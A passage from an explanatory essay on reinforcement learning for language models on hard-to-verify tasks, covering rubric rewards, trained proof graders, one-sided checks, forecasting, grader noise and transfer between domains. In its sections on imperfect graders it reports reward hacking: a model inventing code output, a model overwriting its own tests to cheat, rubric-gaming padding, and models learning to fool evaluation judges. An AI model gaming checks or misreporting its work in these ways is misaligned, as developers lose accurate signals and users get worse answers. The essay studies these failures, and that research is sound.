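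These experiments extend RLVR to more subjects, but the questions still have short, definite answers. Long answers are a more relevant test, and the method mostly failed on them in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained two 3-billion-parameter models on written proofs and on general questions with long answers. On the proofs, the VeriFree reward was so close to zero that the models learned almost nothing.

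Taking the logarithm of the probability solves that problem, since the logarithm of 0.0000000007 is a manageable −21. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, also describes logarithms as more practical for long answers. The models learned with this reward, but they predicted the reference answers no better than models trained only to imitate those answers. The models trained with the reward also almost stopped reasoning. On proofs, Meta's Llama model went from 474 tokens of reasoning to 9.

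Kwiatkowski and colleagues don't have a full explanation. They mention an earlier study in which a related method eventually beat imitation on long answers after about ten times as much training, so the obstacle may be the amount of training required. A more basic problem for open-ended work is that two excellent strategy memos may not share a single sentence, so reasoning that led to a better memo than the reference could make the reference less likely and earn a lower reward.

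### Graders trained on expert marks

The judges in the rubric experiments were general models following instructions. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model specifically to grade mathematical proofs written in ordinary prose. OpenAI has not disclosed the reward it used for its Olympiad model, but DeepSeek's published work shows that a model that reads prose can supply a reward.

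The team collected 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians marked a sample of the proofs, with 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a proof with a fatal flaw. The team then used RL to train a grader that lists a proof's faults and gives it a mark:

grader's reward = 1 − |grader's mark − mathematician's mark|

A grader could earn the full reward for giving a bad proof a 0 even if it invented the faults it listed. The team therefore had mathematicians score the grader's reports too, and trained a second grader on those scores to check whether the faults in a report are real and whether they justify the mark. When the team multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's score, the average quality score of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the marks given to proofs stayed as accurate as before.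 These quality scores are weaker evidence than an independent check because they came from the second grader.

The model that writes the proofs must also assess them. Its reward is 0.76 times the grader's mark for the proof plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. That score depends on whether the model's mark agrees with the grader's and whether the faults it reports are real. The table gives the model's highest possible reward in five cases.

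| Grader's mark for the proof | Model's mark for its own proof | Highest possible reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The model always gets a higher reward for admitting a fault than for hiding it, and an even higher reward for fixing it. Before this training, the model tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the grader could easily find errors.

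As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find. The team had the grader read each new proof many times and used the second grader to check any faults it reported. A proof received a low mark if enough reports of a fault held up, and a full mark if none did. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human marking entirely, and in spot checks its marks agreed well with expert judgement.

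DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for university students in North America on which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked the final proofs, so these results don't depend on the trained grader's scores. They took a lot of computing, because for each problem the model began by writing 64 proofs and checking each one 64 times, then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds.

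This is the strongest demonstration of a reward without an exact check, because experts confirmed the results and DeepSeek started from a far larger model than the other experiments used. But the method relies on the fact that a flawed proof fails at a particular step, and confirming that a step is wrong is easier than finding it. The same approach might work for a legal brief that cites a nonexistent case. It would help less with a research plan whose main fault is that its question isn't worth asking, because the second grader would have no particular error to confirm.

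### Checks that can only find failures

Software tests can prove that a program has a bug but not that it has none, and many other tasks have checks that can rule answers out without being able to confirm them. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliable such checks are on attempts by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Task | Check | Rejected attempts that were wrong | Accepted attempts that were wrong | Share of wrong attempts rejected |
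| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeContests (programming) | a few public tests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| TACO (programming) | a few public tests | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | format and basic rules | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | the model looks for errors | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

Ordinary RL would treat every accepted attempt as a success. On TACO nearly two-thirds of those attempts were wrong, so training would reinforce many programs that merely got past the public tests. Xu and colleagues' method, NOPO, never pushes an accepted attempt up. It only makes rejected attempts less likely, by applying a penalty to each:

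penalty = (2/β) × ln(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

Here p is the probability the model now assigns to the attempt, p₀ is the probability a reference copy of the model assigns to it, and β controls how quickly the penalty fades. If β = 1, for example, the penalty falls to about 18% of its starting strength once the attempt is a tenth as likely as it was. Training therefore spends little effort on mistakes the model has already stopped making.

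NOPO also multiplies the penalty by the share of the group that passed the check. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, each of the 12 rejected attempts gets a weight of 0.25. If none pass, the weight is zero. Making failed answers less likely necessarily makes other answers more likely, and when every attempt has failed, there is no sign that those other answers are better.

Xu and colleagues measured how often the model solved a problem at least once in 16 attempts. Across the four tasks above and another programming test, the average rose from 46.9% to 52.9%, compared with 48.9% for ordinary GRPO. The gain was smallest on OlympiadBench, where the check caught only an eighth of the wrong answers.

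NOPO widened the range of problems the model could solve but did little to make its first answer more likely to be correct. On CodeContests, it raised the success rate for a single attempt from 25.0% to only 26.9%, while GRPO raised it to 37.2%. With 512 attempts, NOPO solved 67.0% of the problems, compared with 51.1% for the untrained model and 48.5% for GRPO.

This is a serious limitation for hard-to-verify work. A programmer with a full set of tests can pick the one correct program out of 512, but an executive with 512 business plans has no such test for the best one. One-sided checks are easy to write for such tasks. They could reject plans that exceed their budget or cite sources that don't exist, but another grader would still have to choose among the rest.

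### Rewards from later events

Some judgements can't be checked when a model makes them but can be checked later. Forecasting is the clearest case. The model receives a question and the information available on a certain date, reasons about it and gives a probability. Once the event has happened or failed to happen, a program can score the forecast. A common measure is the Brier score, for which lower is better:

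Brier score = (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't

A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% will average 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while one who says 100% will average 0.30, which is worse. Honest probabilities therefore score best in the long run, but an overconfident forecast may beat a sensible one on any single question. Training needs many questions to average out this luck.

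Developers can avoid waiting for results by using questions about the past and hiding everything published after the forecast date. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training on 10,000 real questions and 90,000 synthetic ones. An ensemble of seven trained models had a Brier score of 0.190 on recent questions, significantly better than much larger frontier models of the time. The ensemble made a $52 profit, a 10% return, in simulated bets on the prediction market Polymarket.

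Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, also trained the model to gather its own evidence. They used more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions and let Qwen3.5-35B search the web for pages published before each question's cutoff. Training improved the model's calibration (how well its probabilities match actual frequencies) by 30–40% and reduced its average number of searches per attempt from 3.8 to 2.25.

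On 265 test questions, the trained model scored 0.254 on a version of the Brier score, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost. The gap is too small to show which model forecasts better, and Claude Opus 4.5 was several versions old by then. But a small open model matching it is a substantial result for RL on a task that experts find difficult.

Other groups have made the questions easier to produce and harder to cheat on. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a way to generate them automatically from daily news. *FutureWorld* (2026) presents a system that trains a model on events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't leak. Every evening the system collects questions that should resolve the next day, stores the model's forecasts, and updates the model once the results are in. If it can't find a result by the next evening, it discards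 the question, so the model learns only from events with quick and clear outcomes.

The delays between forecast and outcome in this research are short. In the data for *AlphaBet* (2026), another forecasting project, the median question was 8 days from its outcome in training and 6 days in the test. Research directions and business strategies can take years to succeed or fail. Training on past events doesn't fully solve this, because a model may already have read what happened. To train on three-year questions without waiting, developers need a model whose training text ends at least three years ago, or they have to remove every later hint of the answer.

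Forecasting is also easier to practise than acting. A thousand copies of a model can forecast the same election and all be scored against the result, because their forecasts don't affect it. If a thousand copies each recommend a different strategy to a company, the company can follow only one, and nobody learns how the others would have turned out. Training on outcomes could therefore improve a model's forecasts well before it improves its decisions.

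### How far the methods reach

These experiments count against the strongest form of the first view, that RL works only where exact checks exist. Developers can build a usable reward if they have criteria for good work, an example of a good answer, grades from experts, a way to expose failures or a record of what happened. They can also combine methods. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in which using exact checks for closed questions and rubrics for open ones produced better results than using either alone.

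The evidence for the engineering view is still uneven. Only the studies of proofs and research plans had human experts judge the finished work, and the improvement in research plans was fairly small. All the methods also draw on existing knowledge from people or past events, which is plentiful for medical advice but scarce for choosing a new research direction.

| Method | Source of the reward | What it needs from people | Hardest domain shown |
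| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rubrics and checklists | a model's verdict on each written criterion | reference answers, published papers or clear instructions | machine-learning research plans, which experts judged but nobody carried out |
| Reference probability | the model's own probability for a known good answer | a good answer to each question | exam questions in many subjects, with short answers |
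| Trained proof grader | a model trained on expert marks, with a second model checking its reports | marks for proofs and for the grader's reports | Olympiad and Putnam proofs |
| One-sided checks | rejection by a partial check | tests or rules that every correct answer must satisfy | contest programming, logic puzzles and Olympiad-level mathematics |
| Later events | the recorded outcome | questions with a clear result, and reliable reports of it | real-world events, typically days ahead |

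## What training against an imperfect grader does to a model

A grader that is right 90% of the time is sometimes good enough to train on. That depends mostly on which attempts it gets wrong and whether the model can learn to produce more of them.

### The gap between correct and wrong attempts

Two rates describe a pass-or-fail grader. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct attempts that it passes, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong attempts that it passes. If a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, a correct attempt earns TPR on average and a wrong one earns FPR, so

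expected reward of a correct attempt − expected reward of a wrong attempt = TPR − FPR

Statisticians call this difference Youden's index, or J. It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one that passes correct and wrong attempts equally often, and negative for one that passes wrong attempts more often than correct ones.

Suppose a model solves a hard task 2% of the time, and the grader passes 90% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones.

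| | Attempts | Passed by the grader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 20 | 18 |
| Wrong | 980 | 98 |
| Total | 1,000 | 116 |

The grader judges 900 of the 1,000 attempts correctly, but only 18 of the 116 attempts it rewards (about 16%) are correct. If the model succeeded half the time, the same grader would give 90% of its rewards to correct attempts. To match that at a 2% success rate, the grader could pass only about 0.2% of wrong attempts.

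Training can still work here, because J is 0.8 and a correct attempt is nine times as likely to earn a reward as a wrong one. But the signal is weaker than with a perfect grader. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the average difference in advantage between correct and wrong attempts is J divided by that standard deviation, which is 0.8/0.32 = 2.5 here and 1/0.14 = 7.1 with a perfect grader.

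Grading mistakes also create a training signal when every attempt in a group is wrong. At a 2% success rate, 85% of groups of eight contain no correct attempt, so an exact check would give no signal on them. The imperfect grader passes at least one wrong attempt in 57% of those groups, and training then reinforces the attempts it passed. The resulting updates mostly cancel out if the mistakes are random, but add up if the mistakes share a pattern.

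### Random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do to GRPO. In their simplest version, each attempt is either right or wrong, and the share of wrong attempts, p, changes at the rate

−η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is above zero, wrong attempts become rarer until they disappear. If J is zero, the model drifts, and if J is negative, wrong attempts take over. Noise slows learning without changing where it ends, as long as J stays positive. The delay can be long on hard tasks. With the grader above, the formula gives progress about 100 times slower at a 2% success rate than at 50%.

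To test the effect of an imperfect grader, researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 programming problems and randomly flipped some of the unit tests' verdicts. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt.

| TPR | FPR | J | Problems solved after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
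| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results change direction where the theory predicts. At the same J, a grader that failed 70% of correct programs did less harm than one that passed 70% of wrong ones. Training stopped after 1,410 steps, so the experiment doesn't show whether the noisy runs would have caught up. Rad and colleagues also show that noisy runs might not catch up if developers penalize the model for drifting from a reference copy, as many do. The model then settles at a success rate that depends on J, and longer training doesn't improve it.

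*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, broadly supports the theory but includes some exceptions. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped, which corresponds to a J of 0.4. In another study, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

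In one experiment, random rewards, for which J is zero, raised a Qwen mathematics model's benchmark score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one possibility is that the Qwen model had already seen the test questions. A higher benchmark score therefore isn't proof that the grader worked. This concern affects the whole field because, of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

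### Errors the model can exploit

Real graders seldom make random mistakes. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied systematic mistakes by training two small models to add and subtract decimals. They altered a correct checker so that it also passed any answer containing a chosen word. Accuracy reached 85.6% with the correct checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python".

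When the grader rewarded the word "Certainly", the model opened with it and then did most of the arithmetic correctly. Once nearly every attempt contained the word, nearly all earned the same reward, so learning stopped. When the grader rewarded the word "python", the model wrote code it couldn't run and made up the output, so the reward reinforced a habit that produced wrong answers. The damage depended on how common the rewarded habit was at the start and on how well attempts with that habit would have scored under a correct grader.

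The grader's initial error rate poorly predicted how well the model did after training. In another experiment, the grader accepted answers slightly above or below the correct number, and the model's accuracy levelled off early. When the grader accepted near misses on only one side, it made fewer mistakes at first, but the model ended up worse, probably because training pushed its answers consistently in that direction.

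A grader's measured accuracy can therefore be out of date soon after training begins. Suppose the 10% of wrong attempts that pass in the worked example all open in a confident tone. If the model learns to open every attempt that way, the FPR rises from 10% to 100%, and J falls from 0.8 to zero or below. In the experiment with near misses on both sides, the FPR rose to nearly 100% by about step 50.

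Wrongly failing good answers is usually less harmful, because the model can learn to avoid whatever the grader wrongly penalizes. When the checker failed every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo kept answering in English but added repetitive words that caused the language detector to misidentify the language.

Language models used as judges have failed in similar ways. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:", which the judge tended to accept. In another study, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. A developer would quickly notice failures this crude, but failures are harder to notice when the answers still look respectable.

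### Reward hacking of rubrics

Rubric rewards depend on the share of written criteria an answer meets, so a model has many separate criteria to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a medical rubric on the age at which children get a common elbow injury. Its 16 criteria include using the exact phrase "ligament laxity" and having a section titled "Upper Age Limit", and a model could meet both while getting the ages wrong.

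In the study, a team led by the data company Scale AI trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions. GPT-4o mini judged every attempt. Every 20 steps, the models also answered questions from separate benchmarks, and both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded those answers. Sonnet cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini, too much to use on every attempt.

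On medical questions, both judges' scores for the largest model rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then slipped to about 28% by step 600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. Strictness could explain why the stronger judge gave lower scores, but not why its scores fell while the training judge's rose. The science answers also got visibly worse, filling up with repeated headings and placeholder lists, and late in training every one of them ran to the length limit.

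We can estimate J from the two judges' verdicts on individual medical criteria at step 600, if we treat the stronger judge as correct. GPT-4o mini passed 95% of the criteria that the stronger judge passed and 81% of those that the stronger judge failed. J was therefore only about 0.14, when the average training reward was about 98%.

The team's remedy, rubric dropout, leaves out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step. The grader scores every attempt in a group on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only on the steps that include that criterion. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the largest model.

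| Questions | Rubric in training | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical | complete | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medical | about half dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science | complete | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science | about half dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout made long training less harmful but not useful. The science model still lost 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Using the complete rubric and stopping at the best point would have worked better than using dropout and continuing to train, but finding that point requires the expensive judge.

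Redundant criteria in rubrics are part of the problem. If three criteria test for the same thing and training drops each independently with a probability of one half, it drops all three only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raised scores late in training by a further 0.8 points on medical questions and 1.5 on science.

No person graded the answers in this study, most conditions had a single run, and GPT-4o mini is an old, weak judge. But *MetaRubric* (2026) reports the same divergence with both GPT-4o mini and the newer GPT-5.4 mini. It found that judges gave credit for information the answers did not contain.

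A stronger judge helps, but it can't make up for a bad rubric. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a weak judge became more lenient during training and a strong one didn't. Even with the strong judge, other judges that saw no rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The rubric evidently missed much of what made an answer good, a small example of Wu's objection that someone has to define the metric. In another study, models trained against judges that reason before grading learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge used for evaluation. Results checked only by a second model may therefore understate the problem.

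### Exact checks leak too

Even an exact check can test too little or reject good work. Programs that compare mathematical answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, for example by treating 1/2 and 0.5 as different. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% of which were correct. Software tests more often let bad work through. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, an automated attacker found a change that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Tests can also reject a different solution that works because, as OpenAI points out, developers write them to confirm one particular change.

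To check whether code that passes the tests is useful in practice, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project's code. They reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 SWE-bench tasks, along with human-written changes that the projects had merged, without knowing which were which. They would not have merged about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR scaled the AI results to allow for this. After that adjustment, the models' acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below their test score on average.

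Some of the rejected changes had poor style, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the problem. METR doesn't see these faults as a basic limit on what models can do, because the models had no chance to respond to feedback and better instructions would probably have prevented many of the faults. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old.

The tests passed 63 of that model's 95 changes. If maintainers would have merged half of those 63, and the tests failed almost no mergeable change, then the tests passed about half of the unmergeable ones, and J for mergeable code is about 0.5. An exact check can therefore be as poor a guide to the real goal as a language-model judge. Gupta and Joshi mention one such judge that passed 33.6% of wrong mathematical answers and failed 16.2% of right ones, which also gives a J of about 0.5.

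Leaky tests don't always harm training. In one experiment in the same review, leaky tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on other problems almost unchanged, apparently because the model found no pattern in the tests' mistakes that it could exploit. But in another experiment, a model that could overwrite its own tests cheated on 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

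The leak also affects how forecasters should read a time horizon. According to The Decoder, METR's results would put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at about 50 minutes if success is measured by automated tests, and about 8 minutes if it is judged by maintainers. That sixfold difference equals about 9 months of progress if horizons double every 3.4 months, or about 19 months if they double every seven.

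People who think general AI is further away would expect this lag to grow. METR found that acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score. Among models that were the best when released, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so it's unclear from the data whether the lag is growing.

### How much useful training a grader allows

In the rubric experiments, the grader stopped being useful after 200 to 240 steps. DeepSeek likewise ran RL against a learned reward model for only a few hundred steps, but trained R1-Zero against exact checks for 10,400. The comparison is rough because the models and step sizes differ, but it suggests that a mediocre grader can improve a model at first and then limits how long the improvement lasts. Extra computing power only gets the model to its peak sooner.

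Occasionally using a better grader might help. When Egashira and colleagues used the correct checker on one step in ten, runs that had levelled off went on improving, though more slowly than when they used it on every step. To prevent a collapse, they had to use the correct checker on every second step.

If these proportions held for a run as long as R1-Zero's, and experts needed ten minutes per attempt, grading one step in ten would take about 89,000 hours and grading every second step about 444,000. At $100 an hour, that would cost roughly $9 million or $44 million, which a large AI company could afford. The proportions come from small models doing arithmetic, so the true cost could be very different. But money is probably not the main obstacle for work that experts can grade quickly and agree on.

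Waiting is a bigger obstacle for work that can only be judged by its results. Checking one step in ten of a run that long would take 520 years if each research plan took six months to test, even with all the plans in a step tested at once, because training can't continue until each check finishes. Developers would have to train on experts' opinions of the plans instead. How long training remains useful would depend on how well those opinions predict results, and on whether they still do once a model has learned what experts like to read.

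## Whether skill learned on easy-to-verify tasks carries over to the rest

If RL on easy-to-verify tasks improves a model's thinking in general, as Amodei believes, then models need little training on hard-to-verify tasks, and the problems with graders matter much less for timelines.

In an online discussion of AI progress in 2025, forecasters who disagreed about this looked for a number that could settle it. One suggested a ratio:

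transfer = improvement on untrained hard-to-verify tasks / improvement on trained easy-to-verify tasks

One way to measure transfer is to divide the improvement on a hard-to-verify task by the improvement on the easy-to-verify task used for training. In a made-up example, RL on mathematics raises a model's success rate in mathematics from 40% to 80%, and the share of its research plans that experts consider good rises from 50% to 54%. Transfer is then 4/40, or 10%. One forecaster guessed that the true figure was below 10%. Another preferred to count training examples, and guessed that a model needs 3 to 10 times as many from a related checkable task as from the hard-to-verify task itself.

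The ratio is hard to estimate, partly because it depends on the scale used to measure gains. A percentage point is usually harder to gain near the top of a test than in the middle. One way to correct for this is to measure gains in log-odds, the logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate. In these invented cases, the correction greatly changes one answer.

| Trained tasks | Untrained tasks | Transfer in percentage points | Transfer in log-odds |
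| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% to 80% | 50% to 54% | 10% | 9% |
| 90% to 98% | 50% to 54% | 50% | 9% |

Outsiders also don't know what AI companies train on. Claude has become better at Pokémon games, and according to the public stream of its play, Anthropic never trained it on them. One forecaster took this as an example of transfer, while another assumed developers train on any test that people talk about. A new model may also have had better pre-training, which would improve the memos it writes even if nothing carried over from RL. Controlled studies avoid both problems, but most use small models.

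### Training in one field and testing in another

The 2025 studies mainly compared RL with imitation, and *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarises several of them. Chu and colleagues found that models trained with RL handled new rules and new visual versions of their training tasks better than models trained by imitation. Huan and colleagues found that gains from RL on mathematics carried over to other fields more broadly than gains from imitation. These results favour RL as a training method, but we can't tell from them how much of a gain in mathematics carries over to work that nobody can check.

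In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing that question. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the kind of prompt and the grader. One copy practised competition mathematics with an exact check. Another answered open-ended chat requests, and a reward model scored its responses without seeing a reference answer. The table gives scores on one mathematics test and two tests of open-ended conversation, in which a judge model compares each response with another model's.

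| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, exact check | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Questions from many fields, answers compared with a reference | 77.6% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics raised the MATH500 score by 8.2 points and the AlpacaEval score by 25.6, a transfer ratio of 312%. That ratio is high mostly because the AlpacaEval score started so low. It makes more sense to compare the gains with those from training directly on chat. Training on mathematics achieved 45% of the chat-training gain on AlpacaEval (25.6 points out of 56.9) and 71% on Arena-Hard. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 43% and 59%.

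These figures are far above the forecaster's guess of 10%, but they probably overstate how much better the model got at thinking. Qwen3-4B-Base had not been through the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so part of the gain may come from learning to give a complete, orderly answer. Any RL could teach that, and a model can learn it only once. The effect of more data also supports this explanation. A copy trained on 1,000 chat prompts scored 34.8% on AlpacaEval, so 1,000 chat prompts helped as much as at least 5,000 mathematics problems. But an earlier model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions scored only 30.3%. If five checkable questions always helped as much as one chat prompt, the extra training should have closed the gap.

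The gap is less certain, because a reward model and a judge model may give high scores to the same features of a response. When Yin and colleagues replaced the judge with Gemini 3.8 Flash, training on chat still beat training on mathematics, but its lead on AlpacaEval fell from 31.3 points to 13.0. Conversation is also much easier to judge than a research plan, so transfer to research could be weaker.

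Transfer from chat to mathematics was almost complete. The copy trained on chat gained an average of 7.3 points across four mathematics tests, compared with 7.4 for the copy trained on mathematics. Training on varied prompts with an imperfect reward model therefore improved mathematics scores nearly as much as training with an exact check. However, the runs lasted only 60 rounds, too few to show whether the model would have learned to exploit the reward model.

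Training on one kind of task can also make a model worse at others. Cheng and colleagues trained two larger models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not help on every other task. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026), ordinary RL slightly lowered a model's score on a story-based task about assigning people to teams, from 25.7% to 23.5%.

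Cheng and colleagues explain this by separating the choice of a strategy from carrying it out. In their theory, RL on a problem changes how often the model picks each strategy on a new task as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × (growth of the strategy in training)^overlap

Here growth is the factor by which training changed the strategy's probability on the training problem, and overlap measures how similar the two tasks look to the model. Suppose training raises the use of step-by-step calculation from 50% to 90%, a factor of 1.8, and cuts the use of comparison with past cases from 50% to 10%, a factor of 0.2. Suppose also that on a new task with an overlap of 0.5, the model calculated 20% of the time before training and compared cases 80% of the time. After training, it calculates 43% of the time and compares cases 57% of the time. This change improves the model's performance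 if the new task calls for calculation, but worsens it if the task calls for judgement from past cases. Models that start out favouring different strategies can therefore respond differently to the same training.

Training on longer tasks may teach habits that help on other kinds of tasks. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 programming tasks built by experts. Its scores rose by 4.7 to 20 points on all six outside benchmarks they tried. One of these has 20 tasks, each of which is to build a complete software system. These tasks take many hours, far longer than any in the training, and the model went from finishing one of them to finishing five.

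The starting model already had most of the knowledge it needed. On one of the benchmarks, its median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. After training, it was better at covering the whole specification, deriving tests from the requirements, keeping existing features working and finding independent evidence that its answer was right. Agents on *OSWorld 2.0* failed because they lacked similar habits, which consultants and researchers also need.

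All six benchmarks are still programming or command-line work that a program can score. Mehta and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by their group at Surge AI in which training on office work, with no programming tasks, raised a programming score from 20.5% to 26.3%. Skill did transfer between kinds of work, but again to a task with an exact check. Surge AI built the training tasks, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they are useful.

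Chetan Rane of Scale AI, which builds training environments, said there was proof of some generalisation "but there are fundamental limitations" (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). Rane also said AI companies were diverging, with some focusing on programming and others on office work or consumers. They would have less reason to specialise if training on one kind of work also made models good at the others, but they may be choosing which markets to win first.

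### Hard problems within mathematics

Even within mathematics, improvement doesn't spread evenly. *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs* (Noukhovitch, 2026) examined which of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME accounted for the open model Olmo 3's rising score during RL. Noukhovitch labelled a problem hard if the model failed all 32 attempts at it before training, and split the rest evenly into medium (average success rate 3.8%) and easy (22.7%). Most of the improvement came from the easy problems. When training ended, the model still failed all 32 attempts at most of the hard ones. Noukhovitch calls this the Matthew effect, after the saying that the rich get richer.

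A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will fail 32 attempts in a row about half the time, so other studies have given the untrained model more attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a small model got right only after RL, and found that the untrained model solved all of them within 64 attempts. *MATH-Beyond*, by Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, reports that untrained models can solve nearly every problem in some widely used mathematics tests when given 1,024 attempts. On this evidence, RL mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do.

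In some cases, though, RL lets a model solve problems that it missed before, even with many attempts. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reported that unusually long training uncovered strategies that the starting model didn't find even with extensive sampling. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model learned through RL to write formal specifications of what a program should do. Within 256 attempts, it solved 33 problems that the version before RL missed, and missed only one that the earlier version solved. Cheng and colleagues found that RL on mathematics raised the share of problems Qwen solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51% on a planning task it had rarely solved, but lowered that share on most mathematics tests.

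On 240 questions, the average number of different strategies a model used per question fell from 3.24 before RL to 2.66 after. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the untrained model. The untrained model may have used some of these strategies too rarely for them to show up in 16 attempts, in which case RL made them more common but did not invent them.

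Noukhovitch proposes a training method called Never Give Up to make the hard problems learnable and has applied it to mathematics and code. Starting a model partway through a known solution has similar aims. *Reinforcement Learning With Hints* reports that this raised single-attempt success on problems in the 2025 HMMT contest from 31.0% to 37.8%. But the approach needs known solutions, which are scarce for research questions.

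The Matthew effect suggests that training on easy-to-verify tasks will probably improve reliability on hard-to-verify work more than it will produce new ideas. Training on algebra won't lead a model to produce good research ideas if it never produced any before. But reliability still matters a lot on long projects. If a project has 20 steps and one failure ruins it, raising the success rate of each step from 90% to 98% raises the project's chance of success from 12% to 67%.

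### Whether every skill follows the same curve

Anthropic expects hard-to-verify skills to keep pace with easy-to-verify ones. Its *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, states that every capability the company can measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks, "has so far followed the same curve". It suggests that research taste may be another skill that models lack at first and later acquire, as they did with explaining why a joke is funny. Toby Ord disagreed that month, and expected ability on tasks that nobody can verify to plateau at a lower level.

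Both positions fit the same early data. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two skills follow S-shaped curves, one that levels off at 100% and another at 60%.

| Period | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 60% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 8% | 7% |
| 3 | 18% | 16% |
| 4 | 38% | 30% |
| 5 | 62% | 44% |
| 6 | 82% | 53% |
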